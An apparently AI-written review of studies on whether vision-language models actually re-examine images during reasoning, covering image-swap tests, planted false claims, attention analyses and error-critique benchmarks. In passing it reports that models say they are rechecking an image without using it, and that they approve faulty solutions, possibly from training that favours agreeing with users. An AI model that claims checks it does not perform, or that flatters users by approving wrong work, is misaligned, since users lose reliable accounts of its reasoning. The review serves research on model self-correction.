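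The re-check also has to fix more answers than it spoils. Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 692 of the 1,000 MathVista questions right. Repairing 24 percent of its 308 errors would add about 75 correct answers, but spoiling 11 percent of the right ones would cancel that gain. Stronger models have much less to gain. GPT-6.2 Astra gave wrong or missing answers only 2.2 percent of the time on Humanity's First Exam. If 73 percent of those failures were perceptual, repairing half of the rest would raise its accuracy by 0.3 points, and spoiling just over three in a thousand right answers would cancel that gain.

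## Whether a model that says it is checking the image looks at it

Models often write that they are about to check the image again. We can test whether they do by seeing if the text that follows depends on the image.

### When models bring up the image

Jin and colleagues split each chain of thought into ten segments of equal length and had GPT-4.1 mark where visual and verbal reflection occurred. Visual reflection declined along the chain, while verbal reflection peaked midway. Models trained to reason, such as QVQ-72B, produced noticeably more of both than ordinary models.

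Part of the decline in visual reflection may come from the labelling. The labelling instructions given to GPT-4.1 also counted plain description as visual reflection, such as "There seems to be a red circle next to the box". Models tend to describe a picture before they reason about it, so this label would become rarer later in the chain even if a model double-checked at a steady rate.

Jin and colleagues had 14 models without special reasoning training answer questions directly, then again after reasoning step by step. Reasoning raised average accuracy on mathematics by 6.1 percentage points but lowered it by 4.8 points on object counting and by 4.6 on visual grounding, where the model gives the coordinates of a box around a described object. In one counting example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B listed seven vehicles in a scene that contained nine and answered seven, an error that recounting the list would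 not have fixed.

Jin and colleagues also tested models on short sub-questions taken from mathematics and logic problems. The models scored about 20 points lower on sub-questions that needed the image than on those that needed only text. However, over 80 percent of failures in the logic puzzles were wrong inferences from visual content, which the researchers count separately from misperceptions.

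In another test, they covered the details needed for the answer with mosaics. A model that checked the image properly should have found that it could not answer. With the mosaics in place, the models wrote more reflection of both kinds but seldom declined to answer. In one example, OpenAI's o3, which can zoom in on images, enlarged the covered region, found too little detail there, and declined.

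### Swapping the picture

VisualSwap is the image-swap test from *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*. Each question comes with two images, A and B, which look alike but have different right answers. In one pair, for example, a marked angle is 60 degrees in A and 50 degrees in B. After the model has answered from A, the researchers replace A with B, keep everything the model has written, and add a sentence in its own voice, such as "Wait, let me check the image again", from which it continues. They define the cost of the swap as

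drop = accuracy on B alone − accuracy on B after the swap.

The VS-Bench benchmark has 800 image pairs, 200 each from MathVista, MathVerse, MathVision and MMMU-Pro. In each pair, image B comes from the original benchmark, and annotators made image A by altering B with an image generator. Both images have the same resolution, so they take up the same number of image tokens. Five volunteers each examined 50 pairs and found the decisive difference every time.

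The 15 models were all open, and all did much worse after the swap. The table gives accuracy in percent for the two sizes of Qwen3-VL that the researchers studied most closely. Its last column covers a variant in which a user asks for the re-check.

| Model | A alone | B alone | B after the model's "let me check" | B after a user's request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B Instruct | 69.1 | 67.5 | 46.6 | 58.2 |
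| 8B Thinking | 76.0 | 75.8 | 36.6 | 67.5 |
| 235B Instruct | 81.1 | 82.8 | 61.3 | 77.9 |
| 235B Thinking | 88.8 | 84.4 | 34.1 | 85.4 |

The published drops start from accuracy on A, although the formula uses accuracy on B. Starting from A, the 235B Thinking model fell from 88.8 percent to 34.1, almost 55 points, and the Instruct version fell from 81.1 to 61.3, almost 20 points. Starting from B, the drops are about 50 and 21 points, so the choice makes little difference to the conclusion.

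In one failure, the model was asked whether the bar labelled "Burlywood" was the shortest in a bar chart. In A it was not, and the model correctly said so after estimating that Burlywood reached about 8 and the shortest bar about 5. In B, Burlywood was the shortest. The model said it would look again, but repeated the old lengths and kept its answer.

There were also clear successes. When a V-shaped graph replaced a parabola, one model wrote that it had misidentified the function, then worked out the new slopes and corrected its answer. Models can therefore re-examine an image while answering, but they do so unreliably.

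The researchers describe thinking models as nearly three times as vulnerable as instruct models. That ratio holds for the 30B, 32B and 235B Qwen3-VL pairs. In the other comparisons, the thinking model's drop was between 1.1 and 1.8 times as large as the instruct model's.

On the MathVista pairs, the 235B Thinking model scored much lower after the swap when the researchers kept more of its earlier reasoning. It scored 75.0 percent with only the first quarter, 53.5 percent with half, and 29.5 percent with all of it. However, the later parts of a chain also contain more conclusions, and the full text ends with an answer. The model may therefore have been relying on a result it had already stated, and length alone may matter less than it appears to.

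Fine visual detail cannot explain all the failures. In another test, the researchers replaced A with an unrelated picture and counted how often the model remarked on the change and revised or withdrew its answer. The 235B Thinking model did so in 35.6 percent of cases, and the Instruct version in 70.4 percent.

### The same request from a user

The models did far better when a user asked them to look again. The researchers closed the model's answer and added a user message, "Check the image again and re-examine." The 235B Thinking model answered 85.4 percent of the questions correctly, about as many as when it saw B with no earlier text. It also noticed 98.3 percent of the unrelated pictures. The 8B models recovered less completely.

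This is the strongest evidence for the control view. Even with the old reasoning still present and the same new image, the 235B model could nearly always use the image. So a long text full of outdated claims does not make a second reading of the image impossible.

It is less clear why the user's message works so well. The researchers tried its ingredients separately on the 235B Thinking model:

- The markers that open and close a user's turn, with no message between them, gave 37.9 percent.
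- A strange but meaningful warning in the model's own text, which reported an "image hash mismatch" and demanded a manual inspection, gave 47.8 percent.
- A random string of characters gave zero, because the output broke down completely.

Neither a new turn nor an unusual sentence is enough by itself to make the model look at the image. Even after a warning that made it nearly explicit that the picture had changed, the model answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

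Because the inserted sentence may have been unnatural, the researchers also tried swapping the image where a model had written a reflective phrase of its own. Such phrases appeared in 93 to 97 percent of the thinking models' answers, and in 87 to 91 percent of the instruct models' answers when a system prompt encouraged reflection. The results were no better. The 235B Thinking model scored 35.3 percent, against 34.1 with the inserted sentence, and the 235B Instruct model scored 53.1, against 61.3. This test is slightly indirect, because the researchers counted words such as "wait", which may introduce a doubt about the logic without mentioning the image.

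Outside researchers can't run the main test on most commercial models, because the interfaces don't let them insert text into an unfinished answer. With Gemini 3 Flash, the researchers could run only the version in which the user asks the model to check the image, using the company's summary of the model's reasoning in place of the full text. Gemini scored 86.1 percent when the image was swapped, close to its 88.5 percent without a swap. This shows that it can use a new image when asked, but not what it does when it starts a check without being asked.

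### What attention to the image shows

*Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* attributes the failure to a lack of attention to the image. In 100 cases, the researchers measured how much weight the model gave to the image tokens during the 100 tokens before and after each request to look again. In one middle layer of the 235B Thinking model, the score rose from 1.35 to 2.41 after the model's own phrase and from 0.65 to 2.85 after the user's message, an increase about twice as large.

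Much of that difference comes from the lower starting point, since the levels reached afterwards are fairly close. Across the four layers reported for each of the two thinking models, attention was 1 to 30 percent higher after the user's message than after the model's own phrase. Yet the 235B model's accuracy was two and a half times as high after the user's message. The model's own phrase also raised attention, by 48 to 97 percent in those layers. "Saying without looking" is therefore too strong a description, because the model's attention to the image does increase, though this often fails to change its answer.

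An intervention gives better evidence that attention to the image matters. When the researchers doubled the attention weights on the image tokens while the model wrote its re-check, accuracy after the swap rose from 36.6 to 54.8 percent for the 8B Thinking model and from 46.6 to 54.5 percent for the Instruct model. Both models remained well below their accuracy on B alone.

Lyu and colleagues found almost no such benefit. Using their planted false statements, they tried doubling attention to the image and, separately, adjusting the boost at each step. Neither method changed the recovery rate by more than 5 points in either model tested, InternVL3.5-8B or MiMo-VL-7B. Their results could differ from VisualSwap's because the models or the kinds of conflict were different.

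Attention measurements by Lyu and colleagues also suggest that models don't adopt the false statement simply because they fail to look at the image. In nine of twelve combinations of model and task, attention to the image did not differ clearly between answers that adopted the false statement and answers that overcame it. In the other three, the successful answers had about a third more attention to the image. For photographs, the researchers could also check whether attention fell on the object in question. MiMo-VL-7B's attention was 3.9 times as dense on that object as on the rest of the image when it adopted the false statement, and 3.8 times as dense when it recovered. For InternVL3.5-8B, the figures were 1.5 and 3.1, so its successful answers did focus more closely on the object.

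A model may attend to the right part of an image and still not get the right information from it. *Reinforcing Multimodal Reasoning via Token-Level Perception-Grounded Advantage Estimation* (2026) examined, on 100 questions, how the image affected Qwen2.5-VL-7B's certainty about its next word. Using the image sharply reduced the model's uncertainty in correct chains of thought, but in incorrect ones the model attended to the image without extracting the information it needed to resolve its uncertainty. An attention score alone cannot distinguish this failure from a successful reading.

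### Whether longer reasoning weakens the link to the image

By the time a thinking model says it is rechecking the image, it has often written hundreds or thousands of tokens, and several studies find that the image has less influence by then. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) reports that reasoning helps with logic and hard problems, but that longer chains can gradually impair perception and cause mistakes on basic visual questions. It attributes this to "visual forgetting". *Deeper Thought, Weaker Aim* (2026) finds that attention also moves to irrelevant parts of the image when models reason. In all the models examined, attention to the relevant regions was higher when answers were correct.

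In *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, Sammani and Deligiannis (2026) tracked attention in eight models on four image benchmarks. Attention to the image peaked within the first few tens of tokens and then fell, while attention to the model's own text kept growing. Jin and colleagues found the same pattern in Kimi-VL and three Qwen3 models.

Some of this decline is arithmetic, because the number of image tokens stays fixed while the text grows. Suppose a model gives equal weight to every token and starts with 1,000 image tokens and a 100-token question. The image gets 91 percent of the attention at first, but only 48 percent once the model has written another 1,000 tokens, even though each image token still has the same weight as each text token. *Look on Demand* (2026) describes this dilution and argues that it leaves image tokens with little influence. The smaller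 share can have real effects, but it doesn't show that the model has learned to ignore the image.

Sammani and Deligiannis therefore also deleted the image tokens partway through the answer. Deleting them after 50 tokens often lowered accuracy sharply. Deleting them after 200 tokens lowered it by less than 2 points in every combination of model and benchmark except Qwen3-VL-32B on LogicVista, a set of visual logic questions, where it fell from 51.6 percent to 46.0 percent.

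If models often corrected misreadings late in their reasoning, deleting the image at that point should have lowered their accuracy more. The result therefore suggests that looking at the image again late in the reasoning adds little to overall accuracy, though it might still correct some answers and spoil about as many others. The test also provides little evidence about benchmarks with short answers, because deleting the image cannot affect an answer that is already finished. On HallusionBench, for instance, few answers seem to have run past 200 tokens.

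Reasoning can also make a model replace a correct reading of an image with a wrong one. *GeoReason* (2026) cites an analysis of Vision-R1, a reasoning model, in which 55 percent of the errors after full reasoning were perceptual. About a third of those would have been correct if the model had answered earlier. In these cases, the image tokens were good enough and the misreading was not persistent, but further reasoning made the answer worse.

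In the effort comparison from *Humanity's First Exam*, however, longer reasoning brought small average gains on charts and counting. Jin and colleagues found losses on counting, but they tested older models without special reasoning training. Newer models may have become better at reasoning without losing accuracy on simple visual questions, but that would not show that they use the extra text to correct what they misread.

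Timing may also matter less than knowing what to check. *ReGround* (2026) reviews the work on declining attention and examines when returning to the image helps. It finds that a key factor is how well the model diagnoses the problem. For example, a model that has misread a bar in a chart does look at the image when it rereads the axis, but this doesn't correct the error.

### What a swapped picture leaves open

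In VisualSwap, a model's correct answer about image A becomes false only when the researchers change the picture, so the model hasn't misread anything. The test therefore measures how sensitive a model is to changed evidence, and doesn't directly measure whether it can repair its own mistakes.

In ordinary use, a picture does not change halfway through an answer, so a model has good reason to trust what it has already written. Suppose its first, careful reading is right 89 percent of the time, a quick second reading is right 80 percent of the time, and the errors are independent. When exactly one of the two readings is right, it is the first one with probability

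(0.89 × 0.20) / (0.89 × 0.20 + 0.11 × 0.80) ≈ 0.67.

A model that looked again, saw a different value and kept its first answer would be correct about two-thirds of the time, but in VisualSwap it would always be wrong. A model might fail the test because it didn't look, because it misread B, or because it read B correctly but relied more on its earlier text. A user's request might work partly by telling the model that its first answer is in doubt.

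Caution about overruling an earlier reading may explain some of the failures on similar pictures, but it probably doesn't explain the failures on unrelated ones. Even a model with high confidence in its first reading should detect that a geometry diagram has been replaced by an unrelated picture, but the 235B Thinking model usually didn't mention the change.

It is uncertain how the result carries over to a model's own misreadings. If the model finds part of an image difficult, a second look will be difficult too, so the error is harder to repair than in VisualSwap, where the models could usually read B when they saw it alone. But a model that misreads a blurry number may have been unsure of it from the start, and that uncertainty could prompt a useful check. The text in VisualSwap may contain no such warning, because it usually describes a picture the model read without trouble.

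The questions the model got wrong on A are the closest the data comes to a test of its own mistakes. The 235B Thinking model got 125 wrong. After the swap, it answered 45 of these correctly, repeated the same mistake on 72 and made a new mistake on 8. The repeats suggest that it kept relying on its earlier reasoning, though some may have been logical errors that a new reading of the image would not have fixed.

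Even the 45 correct answers may not be corrections. Annotators made A by altering B, so a model that overlooked the alteration would have given B's answer at first. It could then be counted as correct after the swap by repeating that answer.

### Keeping the picture and planting the error

Lyu and colleagues avoid the problem of changing evidence by planting a false statement about an image that stays the same. They also excluded questions that the model got wrong when the planted statement was true. The model still did not make the error itself, but the false statement was never a correct reading of an earlier image.

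With photographs, Gemma-4-26B overcame the false statement 84 percent of the time and ERNIE-4.5-VL only 16 percent. With charts, where the false statement changed a plotted value, recovery ranged from 38.7 percent for ERNIE to 98.5 percent for Gemma. At least one open model can therefore reject a wrong chart value almost every time, provided it can read the chart. Even when the models had originally given the right answer about a photograph with a probability above 99 percent, average recovery was only 47.5 percent.

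Models seem less likely to check an image after a sentence that says they are looking at it. When the researchers put "Looking at the image" in front of the false statement, all ten models recovered from it less often on photographs. Across photographs, charts and pages of printed mathematics, recovery fell from 61 to 44 percent for InternVL3.5-8B and from 70 to 55 percent for MiMo-VL-7B.

With photographs, all ten models recovered more often when the researchers added "Let me check this condition against the image", in the model's own voice, straight after the planted statement. Recovery rose by 2 to 15 points, with an average of about 8. When the planted statement was true, the models still answered correctly at least 90 percent of the time. General suspicion would have made them doubt true statements as much as false ones, so the added sentence must have led them to re-examine the image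 to tell the two apart.

The timing may explain why this phrase worked better than the one in VisualSwap. It came one sentence after a specific claim, before the model had used that claim in further reasoning, and it named the thing to check. In VisualSwap, the phrase usually came after a complete solution and referred only to the image in general.

The same phrase was less reliable on charts. It raised ERNIE-4.5-VL's recovery rate by 30 points but lowered Qwen3.6-35B's by 15. When the planted value was true, Qwen also got about a fifth of the questions wrong with the phrase, all of which it had answered correctly without it. Many of the chart questions take several steps, and the researchers found that the phrase led some of the stronger models to doubt valid intermediate steps.

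In more than half of the recoveries in a sample of 3,000 chains of thought, the model used the right value without mentioning the planted error. Even Gemma pointed out the conflict in fewer than a third of its recoveries. Counting phrases such as "let me check the image" will therefore miss many cases where a model relied on the picture over its own text.

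## What the model relies on when it does not look again

If a model re-checks a chart and still reports 51 for a bar of height 57, the most likely source of the number is its own earlier text. *ReMAP* (2026) measured how much more a model relies on its text as its answer grows. It kept the written reasoning fixed, replaced the images with scrambled versions, and counted how often the most likely next token changed. On V*Bench, which asks about small details in pictures, the rate fell from 15.43 percent early in the reasoning to 2.36 percent late in it.

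Some of that fall is harmless, since a model that has written down the right values no longer needs the image. We also can't tell from the measurement which parts of the text matter, or what happens when the text and the image disagree. *Recompute or Reuse?* investigates both questions.

### Old reasoning in front of a new image

The experiments reuse VisualSwap's 800 image pairs and its basic procedure, in which the model's earlier reasoning about one image precedes its re-check of the other. For instance, on a question about a ruler, Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly answered 4 for the first image, then repeated 4 for the second, where the answer was 7.

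Unlike VisualSwap, the study counts a pair only if the model answers correctly for both images when it sees each one without earlier text. If the model then fails to update its answer, an unreadable second image is unlikely to be the cause. Across 16 models, 4,159 of the 12,800 combinations of model and pair qualified.

A judge model compares each response with both answers. Over N qualifying cases,

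visual update rate = (responses that match the current image's answer) / N

prior-answer rate = (responses that match the earlier image's answer) / N.

The two rates need not add up to 100 percent, because a response can match neither answer (or, rarely, both).

A third measure detects a leaning too weak to change the answer. For a candidate answer a, made up of n tokens, let

ℓ(a) = (1/n) × [log p(a₁) + … + log p(aₙ)],

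where each probability depends on everything that comes before that token. The answer-preference margin is

m = ℓ(current answer) − ℓ(earlier answer).

A positive margin favours the current image. When both answers are a single token long, raising m by 2 multiplies the ratio of the current answer's probability to the earlier answer's by about 7.4.

Models gave the old answer in 79 percent of cases in one of the study's experiments and 34 percent in another. The experiments present the old reasoning in different ways, so comparisons within an experiment are more trustworthy than either figure.

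### Which part of the old text matters

The researchers deleted different parts of the old reasoning and had the model continue from the rest. In one version, they removed the evidence, meaning the written observations, quantities and deductions that supported the old answer. In a control, they removed a similar amount of other text.

| Old reasoning | Current answer | Old answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
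| Intact | 14.32% | 78.77% | 8.35% |
| Other text removed | 15.78% | 77.14% | 8.55% |
| Evidence removed | 59.54% | 14.55% | 26.50% |

Removing the evidence raised the visual update rate by 43.76 points and lowered the prior-answer rate by 62.58 points compared with the control. The update rate rose in all 16 models. The more of the evidence the researchers deleted, the more often the margin favoured the current image.

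Removing only the final answer moved the margin by 0.074, compared with 2.07 for removing the evidence. This fits the two-bar example, where deleting "the answer is 93" hardly matters because the old text still gives the bars as 42 and 51, and the model can add them again.

The experiment defined evidence very broadly, though. A program marked a sentence as evidence if it contained a number, a mathematical symbol, a reference to an answer option, or any word from a fixed list that included "bar", "left", "because", "so" and "answer". Many of those sentences would also state or imply the old answer, so the experiment doesn't cleanly separate observations from conclusions. The broad definition may also have left some chains of thought with too little other text for a control of equal length. The large difference shows that the substance of the old reasoning matters more than its closing line,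 but not that the visual observations matter more than the deductions.

The order of the evidence had a smaller effect. Reversing the evidence sentences raised the update rate by 5.84 points on average and lowered the prior-answer rate by 7.55. The margin moved towards the current image in 14 of the 16 models. Reordering the other sentences had less effect. Models therefore seem to reuse an argument more readily when its statements are in order, but the statements keep most of their influence when they are not.

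Models also gave the prior answer more often when the old reasoning was longer. When the researchers sorted each model's cases by the length of that reasoning, the prior-answer rate was 31 percent for the shortest quarter and 46 percent for the longest. Harder questions may produce longer reasoning, so length itself may not be the cause. Removing the evidence helped in all four quarters.

### What remains after a correct revision

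A model that revises its answer correctly has presumably used the new image, but it might then rely on either the image or the new values it has written. To test this, the researchers took 2,456 cases in which the model had recovered the current answer, deleted the evidence from its new reasoning, left the image in place, and let it continue. For comparison, they did the same in cases where the model had answered from the current image with no old reasoning in its context. The table shows how often the continuation gave the old answer.

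| | New written evidence kept | New written evidence deleted |
|---|---|---|
| With the old reasoning | 9.81% | 69.01% |
| Without the old reasoning | 1.34% | 7.17% |

The deletion did some damage by itself, but far more when the old reasoning was there to fall back on. The extra rise is

(69.01 − 9.81) − (7.17 − 1.34) ≈ 53.4 percentage points.

The current image was available throughout, and the model had already read it correctly once. When its written record of that reading disappeared, it usually went back to the older record instead of reading the image again. This suggests the correction also depended largely on text.

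The situation is artificial because the deletion leaves the old account as the only detailed one in writing. When the researchers left everything in place and asked the question again, models rarely went back to the old answer. The old reasoning raised the rate of old answers by only about 1 point among models that had corrected themselves, compared with 35 points among those that had kept the old answer.

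The researchers also asked for a new calculation, such as doubling the answer. Models that had kept the old answer often carried it into the calculation, giving the result that followed from the old image 54 percent of the time. Models that had corrected themselves rarely did this because of the old reasoning, but they got the new calculation right only 54 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent with no earlier history and 67 percent with a neutral history that contained no evidence. The old text seems to interfere with the calculation even after the model has corrected its answer.

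### The models' own mistakes

All of these experiments use swapped images, so the old reasoning was right when the model wrote it. A smaller experiment in *Recompute or Reuse?* comes closer to ordinary self-correction. The researchers took questions that four Qwen3-VL models had answered wrongly from the original images and asked each model to re-examine the image, with or without its faulty reasoning in place.

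The models corrected between 20.8 and 42.3 percent of their errors with the old reasoning, and between 46.1 and 61.4 percent without it. For the 32B Thinking model, the rate rose from 25.6 to 52.0 percent. A model will correct some errors by chance on a second attempt, but that applies to both versions, so chance alone can't explain the difference.

This is good evidence that a model's earlier text hinders it from correcting its real mistakes. It doesn't show how many of those mistakes were perceptual, because a fresh attempt lets the model redo its reasoning as well as reread the image. The study also leaves out the questions the model had answered correctly, some of which it would get wrong on a fresh attempt.

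### Blocking access to the old reasoning

If the old text is the obstacle, one remedy is to stop the model from using it. The study's method, called a Fresh-State Attention Firewall, works inside the attention mechanism and needs no training. It adds a new user message asking the model to answer the question from the current image only. While the model processes that message and writes its reply, the method adds a term to each attention score:

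−∞ if a token in the new message or reply would attend to the old reasoning, and 0 otherwise.

A score of −∞ becomes a weight of zero, and the remaining weights again sum to one. The old reasoning stays in the transcript, but the new reply can't draw on it. The new message must be blocked from the old reasoning too, because the model's internal representation of the message could otherwise carry the old values to the reply. When the researchers blocked only the reply, Qwen2.5-VL-7B repeated its old answers far less often but gave no more correct ones.

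Across five Qwen models and 1,800 cases, the firewall raised the visual update rate from 35.28 to 53.61 percent and cut the prior-answer rate from 39.22 to 3.67 percent. The average margin rose from −5.49 to +2.97.

The share of responses that matched neither answer also rose, from 26.06 to 43.17 percent. The firewall removed old answers much more often than it replaced them with current ones. Of the 696 responses that had repeated the old answer, 39 percent changed to the current answer, 6 percent stayed the same, and most of the rest matched neither. The firewall also made 17.6 percent of the 625 previously correct responses wrong.

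The models still failed surprisingly often, given that they had answered correctly when they saw each of these images alone. The test conditions may be partly responsible. The new message included an instruction to be concise, and replies were limited to 256 tokens, which a thinking model can easily use up before it reaches an answer. The researchers also selected these cases with a simple answer-matching rule but scored the results with a judge model. The two methods gave different results on about a quarter of the outputs, so the models may never have solved some of the cases. A fresh reading with more room to reason might score higher than 53.61 percent.

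A similar problem makes it hard to say whether a user's request is enough without the block. In VisualSwap, Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking reached 67.5 percent accuracy after such a request. In *Recompute or Reuse?*, the same model gave the current answer only 22.6 percent of the time when a user asked the question again with the new image. Few of its failures were repeats of the old answer, which it gave just 7.0 percent of the time, and about 70 percent of its responses matched neither answer. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the request alone brought no clear gain and made old answers more common, though this result comes from the cruder scoring rule.

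A milder remedy is to have the model describe the picture before it sees the text, then compare the two. Lai and Huang (2026), in *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, tested this on pictures of odd scenes paired with false text from an outside source, such as a misleading caption. GPT-5.1 answered 7.9 percent of the questions correctly when it saw the picture and the text together. When it first described the picture without the text, that description alone was right 49.7 percent of the time. Accuracy reached 84.2 percent when a second call weighed the description against the text.

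The second step helped all six models that Lai and Huang tested, but hiding the text from the first step did not help all of them. Kimi-K2.5 did better when it could see the text from the start (64.0 percent, against 58.8 percent when the text was hidden). Even false text can direct a model to the relevant part of a picture. A model's own earlier reasoning might do the same, which could be one reason the firewall spoiled some correct revisions.

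### Whether it matters who wrote the claim

The success of a user's request in VisualSwap suggests that models may treat their own statements differently from users' statements. *Self-Correction Bench*, a text-only study from 2025, found that 14 models without special reasoning training often failed to correct errors in their own output that they could correct in a user's message. The average failure rate was 64.5 percent, and adding the word "Wait" prevented most of these failures.

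Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, isolated the effect of a claim's source. They planted a false claim in a model's reasoning, such as 5 × 16 = 96, and asked the model to audit its work. In other versions, they presented the identical claim as a message from the user, a result from a calculator, or an entry in the model's memory. They counted how often the model explicitly named the claim and rejected it.

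An outside label raised this rate by 23 to 93 percentage points in the 10 of 12 model and task combinations where the effect was statistically significant. For Qwen2.5-72B on arithmetic, presenting the claim as a memory entry raised the rate from 16.7 to 70.0 percent, while repeating it inside the model's own reasoning raised it only to 23.3 percent, so repetition can't account for the gain. General warnings that the reasoning might contain errors couldn't account for it either. Each setting had only 30 problems. Some reasoning models also had little room to improve, such as DeepSeek-R1, which rejected the claim every time, whoever seemed to have written it.

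The final answers changed much less. After the plain request for an audit, Qwen2.5-72B already gave the right arithmetic answer in 77 percent of cases and Llama-3.3-70B in 70 percent, usually without mentioning the false claim. The outside labels made no statistically clear difference to these rates. The models had redone the sum without saying so, which would not correct a misread bar in a chart.

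The source of a false claim did affect the answer in a separate test on problems Qwen2.5-72B had solved before. The model adopted the claim 83 percent of the time when it appeared in the model's own reasoning, and at most 3.3 percent of the time when it came from an outside source. However, a single instruction to treat the memory entry as true raised adoption to 70 percent.

Other evidence suggests that telling a model that reasoning in its prompt is wrong doesn't make that reasoning harmless. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put failed solutions, often written by other models, into the prompt and told reasoning models to verify them before solving the problem. On hard mathematics problems, accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 points in open models and by less in the strongest commercial ones. In a number puzzle, the new attempts resembled the failed ones in structure.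 The harm persisted even when the prompt stated that the earlier solution was wrong. When the models worked this out for themselves, the Nemotron models recovered, but GPT-OSS-20B stayed well below its usual accuracy.

Lyu and colleagues made the most direct comparison for images by moving their false statement about a photograph from the model's reasoning into the user's prompt. Kimi-VL-A3B's recovery rate rose from 17 to 64 percent, and ERNIE-4.5-VL's rose from 15 to 62 percent. But the rate for Gemma-4-26B, the best of the ten models at overcoming false statements in its own reasoning, fell from 84 to 37 percent. Attributing "the second bar is 51" to the user might therefore lead one model to check the chart and another to accept the number without checking.

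## Whether models can find a perceptual error in a written solution

A model may be able to reread the misread bar in the two-bar chart correctly but never notice the error. In text-only models, finding an error seems harder than repairing it. *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (2026) reviews earlier work in which unguided models struggled to locate errors in a chain of reasoning.

### Scoring a critique

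VISCO, the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, tests critique and correction separately. It has 1,645 questions about images, each with an answer written by one of seven models available in 2024. The answers contain 5,604 reasoning steps, with at most five per answer. Trained annotators marked every step as right or wrong and explained the mistake in each of the 1,346 wrong steps. Of the final answers, 502 were wrong, and another 179 were right despite a mistake in the reasoning.

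A model taking the test sees the image, the question and the solution, and does the annotators' job. It judges each step, explains what is wrong with the steps it rejects, and judges the final answer. If P is the share of rejected items that really are wrong, and R is the share of wrong items that the model rejects, then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Wu and colleagues calculate F1 for the final answers, for the steps and for the explanations. At the explanation level, rejecting a wrong step counts only if the model also identifies the actual mistake. The overall score is the geometric mean:

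critique score = (F1 for answers × F1 for steps × F1 for explanations)^(1/3).

GPT-4o did best of the 24 models, with F1 scores of 63.0 for answers, 57.2 for steps and 39.8 for explanations, which combine to 52.4. It was much better at detecting that an answer was wrong than at explaining why. People scored 86.5, but the researchers gave them the correct answers.

### Misreadings are harder to criticise

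VISCO divides its questions into reasoning tasks, such as mathematics and science, and perception tasks, such as reading text and judging spatial relationships. GPT-4o's critique score was 55.7 on reasoning tasks and 46.8 on perception tasks. People scored higher on perception tasks (88.5) than on reasoning tasks (84.6).

Part of GPT-4o's gap comes from the scoring, because F1 tends to be lower when errors are rarer and the perception tasks contained fewer of them. Random guessing would score about 3 points lower on those tasks for both answers and steps. GPT-4o's F1 for answers was only 5 points lower, so much of that difference may not reflect its ability. But its F1 was 11 points lower for steps and almost 10 points lower for explanations. GPT-4o had the most trouble when it had to say which statement about the picture was false.

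These scores compare types of task rather than types of error, and a solution to a mathematics problem can also contain a misreading of the image. Wu and colleagues examined 100 faulty critiques by hand. On reasoning tasks, 38 percent of the failures came from perception alone and 22 percent from perception and reasoning together. In one example, the model misread the values in an image and approved the step in its critique. The gap between perceptual and logical errors may therefore be wider than the gap between the two kinds of task.

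All the models also called solutions wrong less often than the annotators did. The most extreme, LLaVA-v1.6-34B, rejected only 5.7 percent. Its F1 for answers was 23.6, well below the 37.9 for random guessing, because it approved nearly all the wrong answers. Wu and colleagues suggest that training encourages models to agree with users. This bias should make misreadings of the image especially hard to catch, since often nothing in the written solution looks wrong.

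Once a model found an error, it tended to become too strict and reject later steps that didn't depend on the error. Wu and colleagues confirmed this by having a language model insert an error into the middle of correct solutions. A model that does this may detect that a solution contains an error but fail to identify which steps need changing.

### Newer models

VISCO tested models from 2024. *MMErroR* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 newer ones on 1,997 solutions, each containing a single error that GPT-5 planted and experts checked. The models had to classify each error as a misreading of the image, faulty reasoning, a misunderstanding of the question or a misuse of outside knowledge. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, classifying 66.7 percent of the errors correctly, while two groups of human experts scored 76.2 and 89.5 percent.

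The models did worse when they could also answer that there was no error. GPT-5.2's score fell from 64.3 to 58.5 percent, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 39.5 to 18.1 percent. Evidently, models still often approve faulty solutions. Every solution in the test contained an error, so the results don't measure how often these models would reject a correct one.

Shi and colleagues also found that models were better at diagnosing errors on questions they could answer themselves. GPT-5.2 answered 87.0 percent of questions correctly in a sample where it had named the right type of error, and 71.5 percent in a sample where it had not. This is a problem for self-correction, which requires a model to find errors on questions it has just got wrong.

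Chen, Yao and colleagues (2026) compare perceptual and logical errors directly in *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation*. They took correct solutions and planted one error in each without changing the final answer. A judge model then saw the original and altered versions side by side and had to pick the better one, so guessing would be right half the time.

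| Judge model | Planted misreading | Planted logical error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| GPT-5 with thinking | 96.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4o | 90.3% | 97.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct | 90.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54.8% | 58.4% |

Of the 20 models, 18 spotted misreadings less often than logical errors, but the average difference was only 3 points. The strongest models made almost no mistakes on either.

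The format makes misreadings unusually easy to find, though. If one solution gives the right-hand bar as 57 and the other gives it as 51, the difference shows which value to check. Keeping the final answer correct can also leave a contradiction in the text. If a solution reads the bar as 51 but still gives a total of 99, its values don't sum to that total, so a judge could reject it without looking at the chart.

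The judges did far worse with real mistakes than with planted ones. When GPT-5 with thinking had to choose between two solutions that a single model had written in a similar style, one right and one wrong, it chose correctly only 57 percent of the time for short solutions and 58 percent for long ones. The questions also differed, because the researchers had chosen relatively easy ones for the planted errors. Still, a near-perfect score on planted misreadings doesn't mean that a model will find the ones that occur naturally.

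### What a model needs to repair an error

VISCO's second test gives a model a solution and a critique of it, then asks for a new answer. Its measure is

correction gain = share of wrong answers corrected − share of right answers spoiled.

GPT-4o's gain was 76.2 points with human-written critiques and 28.8 with its own. For InternVL2-26B, an open model, the gains were 59.3 and 6.0. Nine models had a negative gain with their own critiques. Wu and colleagues therefore see critique as the main bottleneck.

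A large gain can leave accuracy almost unchanged because the formula doesn't account for how many answers were right to begin with. A model that corrected 50 percent of the wrong answers and changed 21 percent of the right ones to wrong would have a gain of 29 points, about the same as GPT-4o's with its own critiques. But on VISCO's 502 wrong and 1,143 right answers, it would correct 251 and make 240 wrong.

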